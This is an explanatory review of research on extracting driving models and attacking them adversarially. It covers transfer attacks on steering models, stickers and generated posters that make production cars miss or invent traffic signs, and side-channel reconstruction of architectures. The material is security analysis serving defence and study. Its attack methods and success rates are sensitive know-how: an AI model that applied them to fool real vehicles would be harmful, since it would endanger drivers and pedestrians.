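# Protecting the architecture and hyperparameters of driving models against extraction and leakage

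## What is a driving model, and which of its details can be kept secret?

A driving model is a trained neural network, or a tuned estimator working beside one, that turns data from a vehicle's sensors into something the vehicle can use, such as a list of nearby objects, its own position or a steering angle. Carmakers and their suppliers spend heavily on these models and have mostly kept them closed. A rival who copies one saves that money. Copying a model may also help someone who wants to make a car misbehave, because the usual methods of fooling a neural network work best when the attacker knows how its developers built it. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that four of five attacks on steering models worked about 98% of the time with full knowledge of the model, while attacks without that knowledge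 worked about 4% of the time. They advised developers to keep confidential both the architecture, meaning the types, number, sizes and connections of a network's layers, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose and the network does not learn from data.

### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Sensing collects raw data from cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), wheel encoders, inertial units and satellite receivers. Localisation combines those readings with a map to estimate where the vehicle is and which way it points. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates how fast other road users are moving. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and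 comfortable trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A car built this way contains several kinds of model. Perception and prediction rely on neural networks. Localisation often uses an estimator, a formula that combines the sensors' readings according to how much the developers trust each one. Those trust values are hyperparameters even though no network is involved. Some of this is already public. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) points to open-source systems such as Baidu Apollo and Autoware, which follow the same chain.

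The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which developers train one network on the whole task. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 is the standard small example. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how it turns an image from one front camera into a steering command. The command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r itself becomes infinite on a straight road. During training, the network proposed a command for each image, and the training software adjusted the weights (the numbers a network learns) to reduce the squared difference from the human driver's command. The training data came from about 72 hours of driving. Because good drivers rarely drift out of lane, the team added images from two side cameras, as well as artificially shifted and rotated images, each labelled with a steering command that would bring the car back on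 course within two seconds.

DAVE-2 has nine layers. One normalises the image, five are convolutional (they slide small filters across the picture) and three are fully connected, for a total of about 250,000 weights and other learned parameters. The first three convolutional layers use 5×5 filters and the last two use 3×3, a layout the team chose after trying many. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. The team intended the last three layers to act as the steering controller but could not say where the recognition of road features ended and control began. Such a network therefore contains no list of detected objects for an outsider to read.

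Even a published design leaves many details unspecified. The version of DAVE-2 that Deng and colleagues built for their experiments takes 128 by 128 pixel images and has 6,288,765 parameters, about 25 times as many as NVIDIA's.

Production models are now far larger, and several companies pair them with a separate check. Tesla replaced the hand-written code in Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software, with a single network in 2024. According to the news site Teslarati, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, describes training corrections that flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克称特斯拉FSD v15实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) that version 15, which Tesla released in the United States in November 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a hybrid. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For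 Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, a decoder that generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. In Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, NVIDIA's design with Mercedes falls back on a classical rule-based stack when confidence in the learned model drops. The largest models do not fit in a car, so Waymo trains a big "teacher" and then a smaller "student" that imitates it, which is called distillation. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, does the same for the visual part of its model. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reports that the distilled part helps the model run in real time on in-car chips fed by seven cameras, where a conventional vision-language model would need several seconds per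 run.

### What an owner can hide

Behind any of these models stand an architecture, a set of weights, a body of training data and a long list of hyperparameters. The hyperparameters fall into three kinds:

- **Layer sizes**, such as the number and width of DAVE-2's filters. These belong to the architecture as well. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model stealing, define a network's architecture as the set of hyperparameters that fixes its structure.
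- **Training settings**, such as the learning rate, the number of examples per training step, and the strength of regularisation. Regularisation adds a penalty, usually on large weights, to the error that training minimises, and a number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.
- **Run-time settings**, such as the size of the input image or the confidence a detector must reach before it reports a pedestrian. Developers can change the detector's threshold without retraining anything.

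An owner can disclose some of these details and withhold the rest. NVIDIA published the weights of its open driving model, Alpamayo 1, and the code to run it. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA held back the 80,000 hours of selected driving data and the training recipe. The paper comes with its own 68-million-parameter driving model, data, code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones, which nobody could recover from a finished car.

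Which details of a driving model can be kept secret depends mainly on which ones must ship with the car. The car's computer needs the model's weights, architecture and run-time settings to run it, so every vehicle carries all three in some form, encrypted or not. The developer can keep the training data, training settings and teacher model. A Waymo vehicle, for example, carries the student model trained from the teacher.

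Training settings still leave traces in the weights, though. Training ends near a point where the error plus the weighted penalty can fall no further, so ∇L(w) + λ∇R(w) ≈ 0, where w stands for the weights, L for the error on the training data, R for the penalty, λ for the strength of the penalty, and ∇ for the rate of change with respect to the weights. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack by Wang and Gong in which an attacker who knows everything else about the model solves this equation for λ.

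### What an attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it. Deng and colleagues include the training data and the ability to compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, but definitions vary. Oliynyk and colleagues mostly use the term for an attacker who knows the architecture. *Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021), a case study from the supplier Bosch, uses it for an attacker with any knowledge of the model or its field that helps in choosing inputs.

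The Bosch team copied a traffic-sign classifier with and without using some of the original images. The copy made with only random square blobs as inputs had the right sign among its top five guesses 91.69% of the time. Adding noisy versions of 3% of the original images raised that to 94.47%. The gain is small, but top-five scoring over 43 kinds of sign is lenient and may hide a larger difference.

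"Black-box" also implies more access than the name suggests. It normally means that the attacker can repeatedly feed the model any image and read its answer. Someone standing beside the road can't do either with a passing car.

### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, or an object that someone has altered physically, so that a model gives a wrong output. For a classifier, success is easy to define: the model took the image for a stop sign and now takes it for something else. A steering model outputs a number, and the number shifts a little with any change to the image. Deng and colleagues therefore set a threshold. If f is the model, x the original image and δ the alteration, the attack succeeds when

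|f(x+δ) − f(x)| > Δ.

They expressed steering on a scale from −1 to 1 and chose Δ = 0.3. Their three models had typical errors of 0.09 to 0.11 on ordinary test images, so a successful attack moves the steering by roughly three times the model's normal error. The success rate of all five attacks began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its Δ. The formula compares the model's steering on the altered image with its steering on the original, not with the correct angle. An attack can therefore count as a success even if the model was already steering badly or the alteration improves its steering.

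A white-box attacker finds δ by computing the gradient and shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that changes the output most. A black-box attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, so they send the target many inputs, record the outputs, and train a surrogate model on the pairs. They then use the surrogate's gradients to make adversarial examples and try them on the target. An example transfers if it was made on one model and also works on another.

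Lekkala and colleagues trained a surrogate of a pedestrian detector using only synthetic images and the detector's outputs. The surrogate was clearly worse than the original, scoring 85.7% for overlap between predicted and true positions against the original's 96.1%, but it was good enough to prepare an attack. Noise prepared on the surrogate fooled the original at a strength of 7%, compared with 5% for noise prepared on the original itself. The team also develops a commercial product against model extraction, so it has some interest in presenting the threat as serious. Attacks prepared on a surrogate clearly can transfer to the original, but one detector cannot show how often they do.

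### What counts as a copy

Building a surrogate is one form of model extraction, which means recovering a model's architecture, hyperparameters, weights or behaviour without the owner's permission. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three goals for extracting behaviour. O denotes the target model and Ô denotes the copy.

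- **Functional equivalence** means Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.
- **Fidelity** is the share of inputs, drawn from some chosen collection, on which Ô and O agree.
- **Task accuracy** is the share of inputs on which Ô gives the right answer, whatever O says.

If a target reads a particular faded stop sign as a speed limit, a copy with high fidelity repeats the mistake, while a copy with high accuracy reads the sign correctly. A competitor would prefer the accurate copy, but someone preparing an attack wants the one with the same mistakes, in order to exploit them. Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity only as agreement between class labels. A steering model outputs an angle instead of a label, so agreement has to mean that two angles are within some tolerance of each other. The fidelity figure depends on that tolerance, much as the attack success rate depends on Δ.

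An attacker who sees only a network's inputs and outputs cannot recover its exact weights, because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. For example, a ReLU neuron, a common type, passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling all its incoming weights (including the bias) and halving its outgoing ones does not change the network's outputs. Reordering the neurons within a layer has no effect either. The attacker can at best find one of the many equivalent networks. That is enough for preparing adversarial examples, because an equivalent network responds to every altered image just as the target does.

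### Who might want the details, and what they can reach

Jagielski and colleagues name two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance, and a leak of its details can serve both. Through theft, the owner loses valuable property, because finding a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final training run. Even a leaked layer list therefore has value, and a rival can reuse a new architecture for a different task. Reconnaissance makes attacks more effective, because a black-box attacker who obtains a faithful copy can work on it as a white-box attacker would.

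| Attacker | Likely aim | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Save development cost | Hardware, internal messages and motion of any car they buy |
| Saboteur | Make cars misbehave | Motion seen from the road; the rest after buying the same model |
| Car owner | Unlock or change functions | Hardware and internal messages of their own car, for years |
| Insider | Money, a new job, a grievance | The developer's computers, including training data and teacher models |
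| Researcher | Find and publish weaknesses | Purchased cars or bare chips, and any public code |

The car's hardware holds the model, and a running chip has side channels, physical by-products such as power use and radio emission that can reveal what it is computing. The car's internal messages are fairly easy to access. Bojarski and colleagues collected the human driver's steering angle for DAVE-2 by tapping the car's Controller Area Network, the shared wiring that connects its control units. Anyone with a camera can record the car's motion, but it reflects the model's output only after planning, control and the car's mechanics have acted on it. The developer's computers hold the most information and are the hardest for an outsider to reach. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision, four of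 which extract information: data exfiltration, model extraction, side-channel attacks, and membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data.

Most research on extraction assumes that the model runs on a remote server and answers queries. A car's buyer, unlike a cloud customer, physically possesses the weights. But the buyer can't easily submit thousands of chosen images and read the model's answers without access to the computer between the cameras and the steering.

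## Does hiding a driving model's details weaken attacks on it?

Deng and colleagues recommended secrecy because their attacks worked far better on a model the attacker knew than on an unknown one. That gap is weak evidence for hiding the architecture and hyperparameters, though, because their white-box attacker also had the weights. Later tests on production cars suggest further reasons why attacks fail, some of them unrelated to secrecy.

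### The 2020 experiment

Deng and colleagues trained three steering models on the same road images, which the online school Udacity had published for a competition. The training set has 33,805 front-camera frames and the test set has 5,614. The first model, Epoch, came from the competition and has 33.6 million parameters. The second, their version of DAVE-2, has 6.3 million. The third is the image classifier VGG16 with its last layer replaced by a small network that outputs a steering angle, and it has 68.2 million parameters.

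The three models would have ranked sixth to eighth in the competition. A model that always steered straight ahead would have had about twice their error. The team left out the top three entries, which take video as input, because the attacks did not apply to them.

The threshold for success, a shift of 0.3 on the team's scale of −1 to 1, is hard to convert into degrees. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), who attacked similar models with the same Udacity data in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, report that the data give each angle divided by 25. On that scale, 0.3 would be 7.5 degrees, but their scaled angles run from −2.05 to 1.9, so the two teams may not have used the same scale.

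The five attacks differ in how they find the alteration δ:

- IT-FGSM computes the gradient and shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that moves the steering towards a target. It repeats this five times.
- Opt searches for a small alteration to one image by minimising ‖δ‖₂ + J(x+δ, f(x)+Δ). The first term is the size of the alteration. The second, J, measures how far the model's output on the altered image is from the original output plus Δ.
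- Opt_uni starts from an alteration for one image and adjusts it on each further image, until a single pattern works on the whole dataset.
- AdvGAN trains a second network to produce an alteration for any image it receives, while a third network learns to tell altered images from originals.
- AdvGAN_uni trains the same kind of generator to produce one pattern for all images.

In the white-box setting, every attack except IT-FGSM succeeded on 91.2% to 100% of the images, averaging 98%. IT-FGSM's success rate was 59.2% on Epoch, 31.8% on DAVE-2 and 16.2% on VGG16. On one sample image, Epoch's steering moved from −0.04 to 0.03 under IT-FGSM and to 0.67 under Opt_uni.

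For the black-box setting, the team dropped IT-FGSM and Opt, which need information from the target model while the car is driving. The team used the other three attacks to make adversarial examples on each model, then tried them on the other two. The table gives those 18 results, with the white-box results in bold for comparison.

| Attack | Made on | Success on Epoch | Success on DAVE-2 | Success on VGG16 |
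|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt_uni | Epoch | **100%** | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| AdvGAN | Epoch | **100%** | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| AdvGAN_uni | Epoch | **99.8%** | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Opt_uni | DAVE-2 | 9.8% | **99.9%** | 2.6% |
| AdvGAN | DAVE-2 | 2.5% | **99.5%** | 0.4% |
| AdvGAN_uni | DAVE-2 | 6.4% | **96.4%** | 8.4% |
| Opt_uni | VGG16 | 3.9% | 30.0% | **99.9%** |
| AdvGAN | VGG16 | 0.6% | 0.1% | **98.0%** |
| AdvGAN_uni | VGG16 | 1.3% | 1.7% | **96.3%** |

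Across the 18 transfer results, the average success rate is about 4.4% and the median is 2.1%, with seven results below 1%. The highest by far came from Opt_uni examples made on VGG16, which fooled DAVE-2 30% of the time. Without that result, the average falls to 2.8%. Transfer success also depended heavily on the attack, averaging 8.7% for Opt_uni, 3.7% for AdvGAN_uni and about 0.7% for AdvGAN.

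The average is a fair estimate of what an attacker can expect from picking a surrogate and an attack blindly. The 30% is more relevant for an attacker who owns a car of the same type, because they can try several combinations and keep the one that works.

Deng and colleagues also concluded that examples made on VGG16, their most complex model, transfer best. That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 30% result. Against Epoch, all three attacks did better with examples made on DAVE-2, the smallest model, than with examples made on VGG16.

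The low transfer rates surprised the team, because earlier work on image classifiers had found that adversarial examples often carry over from one architecture to another. One explanation is that classifiers trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. The team guessed, but did not test, that steering models, which output a number, fit the data in different ways, so an alteration made for one has little effect on another.

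Secrecy also looked attractive because none of the four other defences the team tried stopped all five attacks. Retraining Epoch on adversarial examples cut IT-FGSM's success rate from 59.2% to 39.3% but barely affected the other four. The best detector compared the model's output on each image with its output on a simplified copy. It caught 78% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images. When the team made it sensitive enough to catch nearly all attacks, it flagged 40% of normal images.

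### What the comparison left out

The white-box attacker in this experiment knew the architecture, hyperparameters, training data and weights. The black-box attacker used a model trained on the same data but with a different architecture and weights. Because the architecture and weights changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them accounts for the fall from 98% to 4%.

Deng and colleagues could have tested whether secrecy of the architecture or of the weights matters more by training DAVE-2 twice from different starting points and trying adversarial examples made on one copy against the other. If those examples had worked nearly as well as white-box ones, hiding the architecture would be valuable. If they had failed, the weights would be what needs protecting, and publishing the layer list would add little risk. The researchers assume the first outcome when they advise hiding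 "model architecture, hyperparameters".

An architecture's name can leave a lot unspecified. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and the 2020 version differ greatly in size, and Chernikova and colleagues report 467 million parameters for a third version they built with the same number of convolutional and fully connected layers. An attacker who learned only that a car runs "DAVE-2" would still have to find the layer sizes and the image size.

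The black-box attacker was also weaker than the team's own definition, which lets the attacker query the target and train a surrogate on its answers. The stand-in models in the experiment never saw the target's outputs. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides black-box attacks on driving systems into query-based and transfer-based ones, and the 2020 study tested only the second kind. A surrogate trained on the target's answers might resemble the target more closely than an unrelated model does, so 4% may understate the risk. However, every model in the experiment learned from the same images, which tends to make 4% overstate the risk, because a carmaker's rivals and saboteurs normally do not have its driving footage.

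The 4% rate also understates the effect because the threshold excludes smaller steering errors. A transferred example that shifts the steering by 0.2 counts as a failure, although the study's illustration shows that a car steering 0.2 off course drifts away from its path. The study does not report how often transferred examples caused smaller errors.

The largest problem is that Deng and colleagues assumed the attacker had already planted malware in the car, for instance while the car was downloading a software update. The malware intercepts the camera images and alters them before they reach the model. The black-box attacker has the same malware and loads it with alterations prepared elsewhere.

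Chernikova and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker controls one or more of the car's electronic control units. The attacker can then forge messages from the camera because the car's internal network does not check who sent a message. Both teams used adversarial examples because a slight change to the image would go unnoticed, unlike replacing the whole image.

Someone with that much control over the car's computers can probably also record the model's inputs and outputs, and may be able to copy the model file. An attacker who has malware in the car but knows nothing about the model is therefore fairly unusual, and secrecy looked most useful against this kind of attacker. The more familiar worry is that someone without access to the car will put a sticker on a sign or the road. The 2020 study did not test printed alterations.

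### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

Many cars now read speed-limit and stop signs with a camera and show them on the dashboard. Their makers keep the models closed, so attacking them tests whether secrecy protects them in practice. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of this kind in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

The team borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra and a Mazda CX-30, all from 2023, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not disclose which four they tested, and they call them C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. The team put the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove towards them at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. They estimate that the results apply to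 at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car the five brands sold, although the team drove only one model from each of four brands.

The team used "hiding" attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from recognising it. They chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, whose inventors had shown that they transfer between models. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt all three. They prepared each attack on two public object detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, without knowledge of the cars' own models.

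The team tested 30 combinations of five car-and-sign pairings, three attack methods and two surrogate models, driving each one three times. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop sign on C2. One was RP2 prepared on Faster R-CNN, and the other was SIB prepared on YOLO v5. The other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers report for transfer between research models.

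The two successes are evidence against secrecy as a safeguard. The attackers knew nothing about C2's model, used publicly available detectors, and made the car miss a stop sign every time. RP2 had transferred less than 20% of the time in its inventors' tests. The 28 failures are less conclusive than they look, since an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight.

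Secrecy may be one reason so many attacks failed, because a surrogate that differs from the target produces poor attacks. Wang and colleagues found another possible reason, which they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still reacted as though the sign were there. Once these cars detect a sign, they store its type and position until they have passed that position.

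This makes hiding a sign much harder. The attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough to store it. An "appearing" attack, which makes a car see a sign that does not exist, becomes easier for the same reason, since it needs to work only once. Suppose a car has m chances to detect the sign on its approach and the attack succeeds at chance j with probability f_j. Then

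P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, the hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack works 96.9% of the time. The formulas treat the chances as independent, but successive views of one sign in the same light are correlated, so the real figures are probably less extreme.

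The team then reran the three hiding attacks on research detectors, using printed signs, and scored them in both white-box and transfer settings. The white-box columns give results on the detector that each attack's inventors used. The transfer columns average over six other detectors.

| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, allowing for memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, allowing for memory |
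|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Full knowledge of the model raises the average success rate from about 39% to 64% when attacks are scored frame by frame, and from about 13% to 19% when the car's memory is taken into account. RP2 and FTE did slightly better on unfamiliar detectors than on their own, but the two sets of results use different targets, so the comparison isn't clean. For these attacks, the car's memory reduces the risk more than the attacker's lack of knowledge about the model does. The memory would work the same way even if a carmaker published its entire sign-reading model.

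Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because C1 did not store signs and all six attacks on its stop-sign reader still failed. The two attacks on C2 succeeded even though C2 does store stop signs, so they must have kept the sign hidden for the whole approach. Wang and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may tune some sign types differently or use older models, but they could not look inside the cars to check. For the same reason, they could not run a white-box attack on any of the four cars, so the study cannot show how much worse the cars would have done if their makers had published the models.

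### Rules and controllers outside the model

Software that processes a driving model's output before it reaches the steering can defeat an attacker who knows the model completely. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They attacked three publicly available agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, each a complete driver that includes the model, the controller and any extra rules. The attacker had the camera model's weights and could place a printed patch in the scene, but could not alter the GPS signal or any other part of the agent.

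Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents once the team had corrected the patches for the simulator's lighting. Patches designed to steer the car, which the team tried against TCP and NEAT, all failed at first. They shifted each model's chosen direction as the attacker wanted, but the steering command hardly changed.

Both agents have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS point on the route if the model's chosen direction is too far from the direction of that point. A standard controller converts the desired path into steering and throttle and smooths the commands. When the team switched off TCP's rules, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. With NEAT, the attack failed even without the rules, probably because of the controller. The team estimates that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

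The rules were not secret, since the code of all three agents is public. They worked because the attacker could not change the GPS reading, and this kind of protection still works when all the details are public. However, the rules protected only steering, and a car that stops without reason in traffic is also dangerous.

Wong and colleagues add that an attacker who studied an agent's rules might design around them, and they suggest research on how such settings could leak. Run-time settings outside the model may therefore be worth hiding too. The experiments by Wong and colleagues cover two places in one town and include no transfer tests.

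### Newer comparisons of white-box and transfer attacks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find a large gap between white-box and transfer attacks when the attack uses a fine pattern tuned to one network, but the gap can disappear when the attack relies on features that many networks have learned.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the 2020 experiment. It presents a pattern painted on a car that makes other cars misjudge the painted car's position. As a self-driving car passes, it sees the pattern from changing angles, and its detector places the painted car slightly closer to the self-driving car's lane in each frame. The planning software predicts that the painted car will cut in, so the self-driving car brakes.

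The team used recorded scenes from the public driving dataset nuScenes to attack three detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from camera images. In the two main scenarios, the white-box pattern caused hard braking, which the team defined as at least 3 m/s², in 55% to 62% of cases on average, depending on the planning software. The highest rate among the scenarios with a specially designed pattern was 87.5%, but that scenario had only eight cases.

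They then tried patterns made on one detector against the other two. On its own detector, a pattern moved the painted car's apparent position by 0.43 to 0.68 metres by the third frame. On the others, the largest shift was 0.13 metres, and one pattern moved the car in the wrong direction. The average shift over the six transfers was about 0.05 metres, a tenth of the white-box figure. The team gives no braking rate for transferred patterns, so these distances cannot be compared directly with the 98% and 4% from 2020, but they point the same way, and on much newer models.

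Models that plan the whole path are vulnerable to white-box attacks too. Many recent planners generate candidate paths, score them and drive the highest-scoring one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners of this type by changing each pixel of the front-camera image by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. With full access to the weights, the attack succeeded every time on all four planners. The planner then caused a collision in between 25.8% and 50.7% of the attacked scenarios. Preparing the altered image took one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

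The team chose a white-box attacker as the strongest one a defender should plan for, so these figures cannot show how much secrecy would help.

An attack designed for one driving model can be weak against another, even when the two are related. *UniAda* (2026) describes an attack on CILRS, an end-to-end model that learned to drive in the CARLA simulator. The attack's alterations had a weak effect on CILR, a closely related model, as did those of the two rival methods the researchers tested.

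Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond Crash*. They drove a car with a screen on its back in front of a self-driving car, and patterns on the screen gradually led the self-driving car to a destination the attacker chose. This worked on 34 of 39 routes in simulation. The attack had high success rates against two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP, which the team takes as evidence that the patterns transfer well. The team also argues that an attacker could often infer the likely architecture from a vehicle's make and model, and perhaps obtain the weights too. If so, secrecy protects a mass-produced car less than the 2020 comparison suggests.

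The attack that differs most clearly from the 2020 result imitates a traffic sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator that draws pictures from written descriptions to make posters that a detector identifies as a stop sign or speed-limit sign. The posters look like street art, such as a stop-sign shape with a ghost painted on it. Of the 121 people the team surveyed, 21% thought a picture contained a real sign.

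The team made the stop-sign images on YOLO v5 and then tried them on seven other detectors, in a simulation that pasted the images into 1,000 street scenes. The images succeeded 82.2% of the time on YOLO v5 and 82.8% on average on the other seven, so knowing the model brought no advantage. In the same test, an older attack, the appearing version of SIB, behaved as the 2020 study would predict. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector its inventors had used to prepare it and 5.4% on average on the others.

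Ma and colleagues say they do not know why their images transfer so well. A likely reason is that any detector trained to find stop signs has to learn their shape and colour, and the generator puts those into the image. In their tests, success stayed at 82% when they removed the word from the sign and fell to 62% when they removed the shape. SIB instead adjusts individual pixels, so it can exploit quirks of one network. If this explanation is right, hiding an architecture does little against an attack that uses what all the architectures have in common.

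The images fooled one detector, DETR, 42% of the time in simulation and 99% of the time with printed posters outdoors, and the team does not explain the difference.

They also drove two production cars of different brands past the posters, ten times for each arrangement, and the cars displayed a false speed limit or children-crossing sign 97% of the time. The much lower 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured was for hiding real signs, which is much harder than making false ones appear in a car that remembers what it has detected. In Wang and colleagues' tests on research detectors, SIB's transfer success, allowing for memory, was 12.4% when it hid signs and 64.2% when it made them appear.

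## Which details help an attacker most?

Unlike the 2020 steering experiment, experiments on image classifiers can separate the benefit of knowing the architecture from that of knowing the weights. Adversarial examples made on one network often fool another with the same architecture but different weights, so knowing the architecture alone can help an attacker a lot. It helps much less if the attacker already has a similar network or can combine many public ones.

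### Why a matching architecture helps

An attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient and hopes that the target's gradient points the same way. Let g be the gradient of the target's error with respect to the pixels, and ĝ the surrogate's gradient for the same image. A small alteration δ raises the target's error by about g · δ. If δ can have at most size ε, a white-box attacker does best by pointing it along g, which raises the error by ε‖g‖. An attacker who points it along ĝ raises the error by

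ε‖g‖ × S, where S = (g · ĝ) / (‖g‖ ‖ĝ‖).

S is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A surrogate with S = 0.3 achieves about 30% of the white-box effect. Two random directions in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image typically have an S within about 0.02 of zero, so even a modest S means that the networks have something in common.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports that S predicted transfer well among classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. When S was higher, alterations made on the surrogate were more similar to those made on the target. The factor ‖g‖ depends only on the target, so some models are easier to fool whatever surrogate the attacker uses. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) notes that this evidence covers only two-class problems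 and attacks not designed to transfer.

Transfer also tends to grow with architectural similarity, according to *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021). Networks with the same layers compute gradients through the same operations and probably learn similar features. A convolutional network builds its answer from small neighbouring regions of the image, while a vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and compares all of them with one another, so the two may recognise a stop sign from different details.

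### Same architecture, different weights

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, ran the comparison that the steering study lacked. They trained six architectures on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a separate surrogate of each. Their attack took many small steps and changed each pixel by at most 3.1% of its range.

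When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but different weights, the attack succeeded 60% to 98% of the time, averaging 80%. The average across the 30 pairs with different architectures was 54%, but results varied widely. Examples made on AlexNet, an older and simpler network, fooled the other five networks only about 10% of the time, while examples made on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16 87% of the time. Examples made on a second VGG-16 fooled it 74% of the time, so a surrogate with the target's architecture is not always the best one.

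Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, repeated the exercise with a more realistic attacker, whose system, ModelSpy, reconstructs a network's architecture from the radio signals that a graphics chip emits. They trained a surrogate with each reconstructed architecture and used the surrogates to attack five victim architectures on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attack was FGSM, the single-step version of the IT-FGSM attack in the steering study, with ε = 0.03, which moves each pixel by 3% of its range.

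The reconstructed architectures raised the success rate by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100, compared with what the team calls an ensemble of surrogates. They came within 4 points of the exact architecture in every case. The gains varied widely between victims. The table's fourth column gives the best result among the four surrogates with the wrong architecture.

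| Victim | Reconstructed architecture | Exact architecture | Best wrong architecture | "Ensemble" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 44% | 47% | 17% | 17% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 49% | 49% | 40% | 31% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 64% | 68% | 60% | 42% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 56% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 59% | 20% | 24% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 53% | 52% | 27% | 27% |
| VGG, CIFAR-100 | 51% | 49% | 48% | 39% |
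| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 74% | 74% | 68% | 52% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 66% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 53% | 56% | 38% | 31% |

Reconstructing the architecture helped the attacker most against the ViT. On CIFAR-10, it nearly tripled the success achieved with the best wrong guess. For VGG on CIFAR-100, an AlexNet surrogate reached 48%, and the reconstruction added only 3 points. ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 worked almost perfectly as surrogates for each other, so an attacker who knows a network's family may not need to know its number of layers.

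The "ensemble" baseline is weaker than its name implies. Its figures match the average of the five single-surrogate results in each column, which is what an attacker would expect from picking one of the five at random. A real ensemble attack prepares each image on all the surrogates at once and could do better. The reconstruction beat the best wrong architecture by about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, but an attacker could find that surrogate only by trying several on the target.

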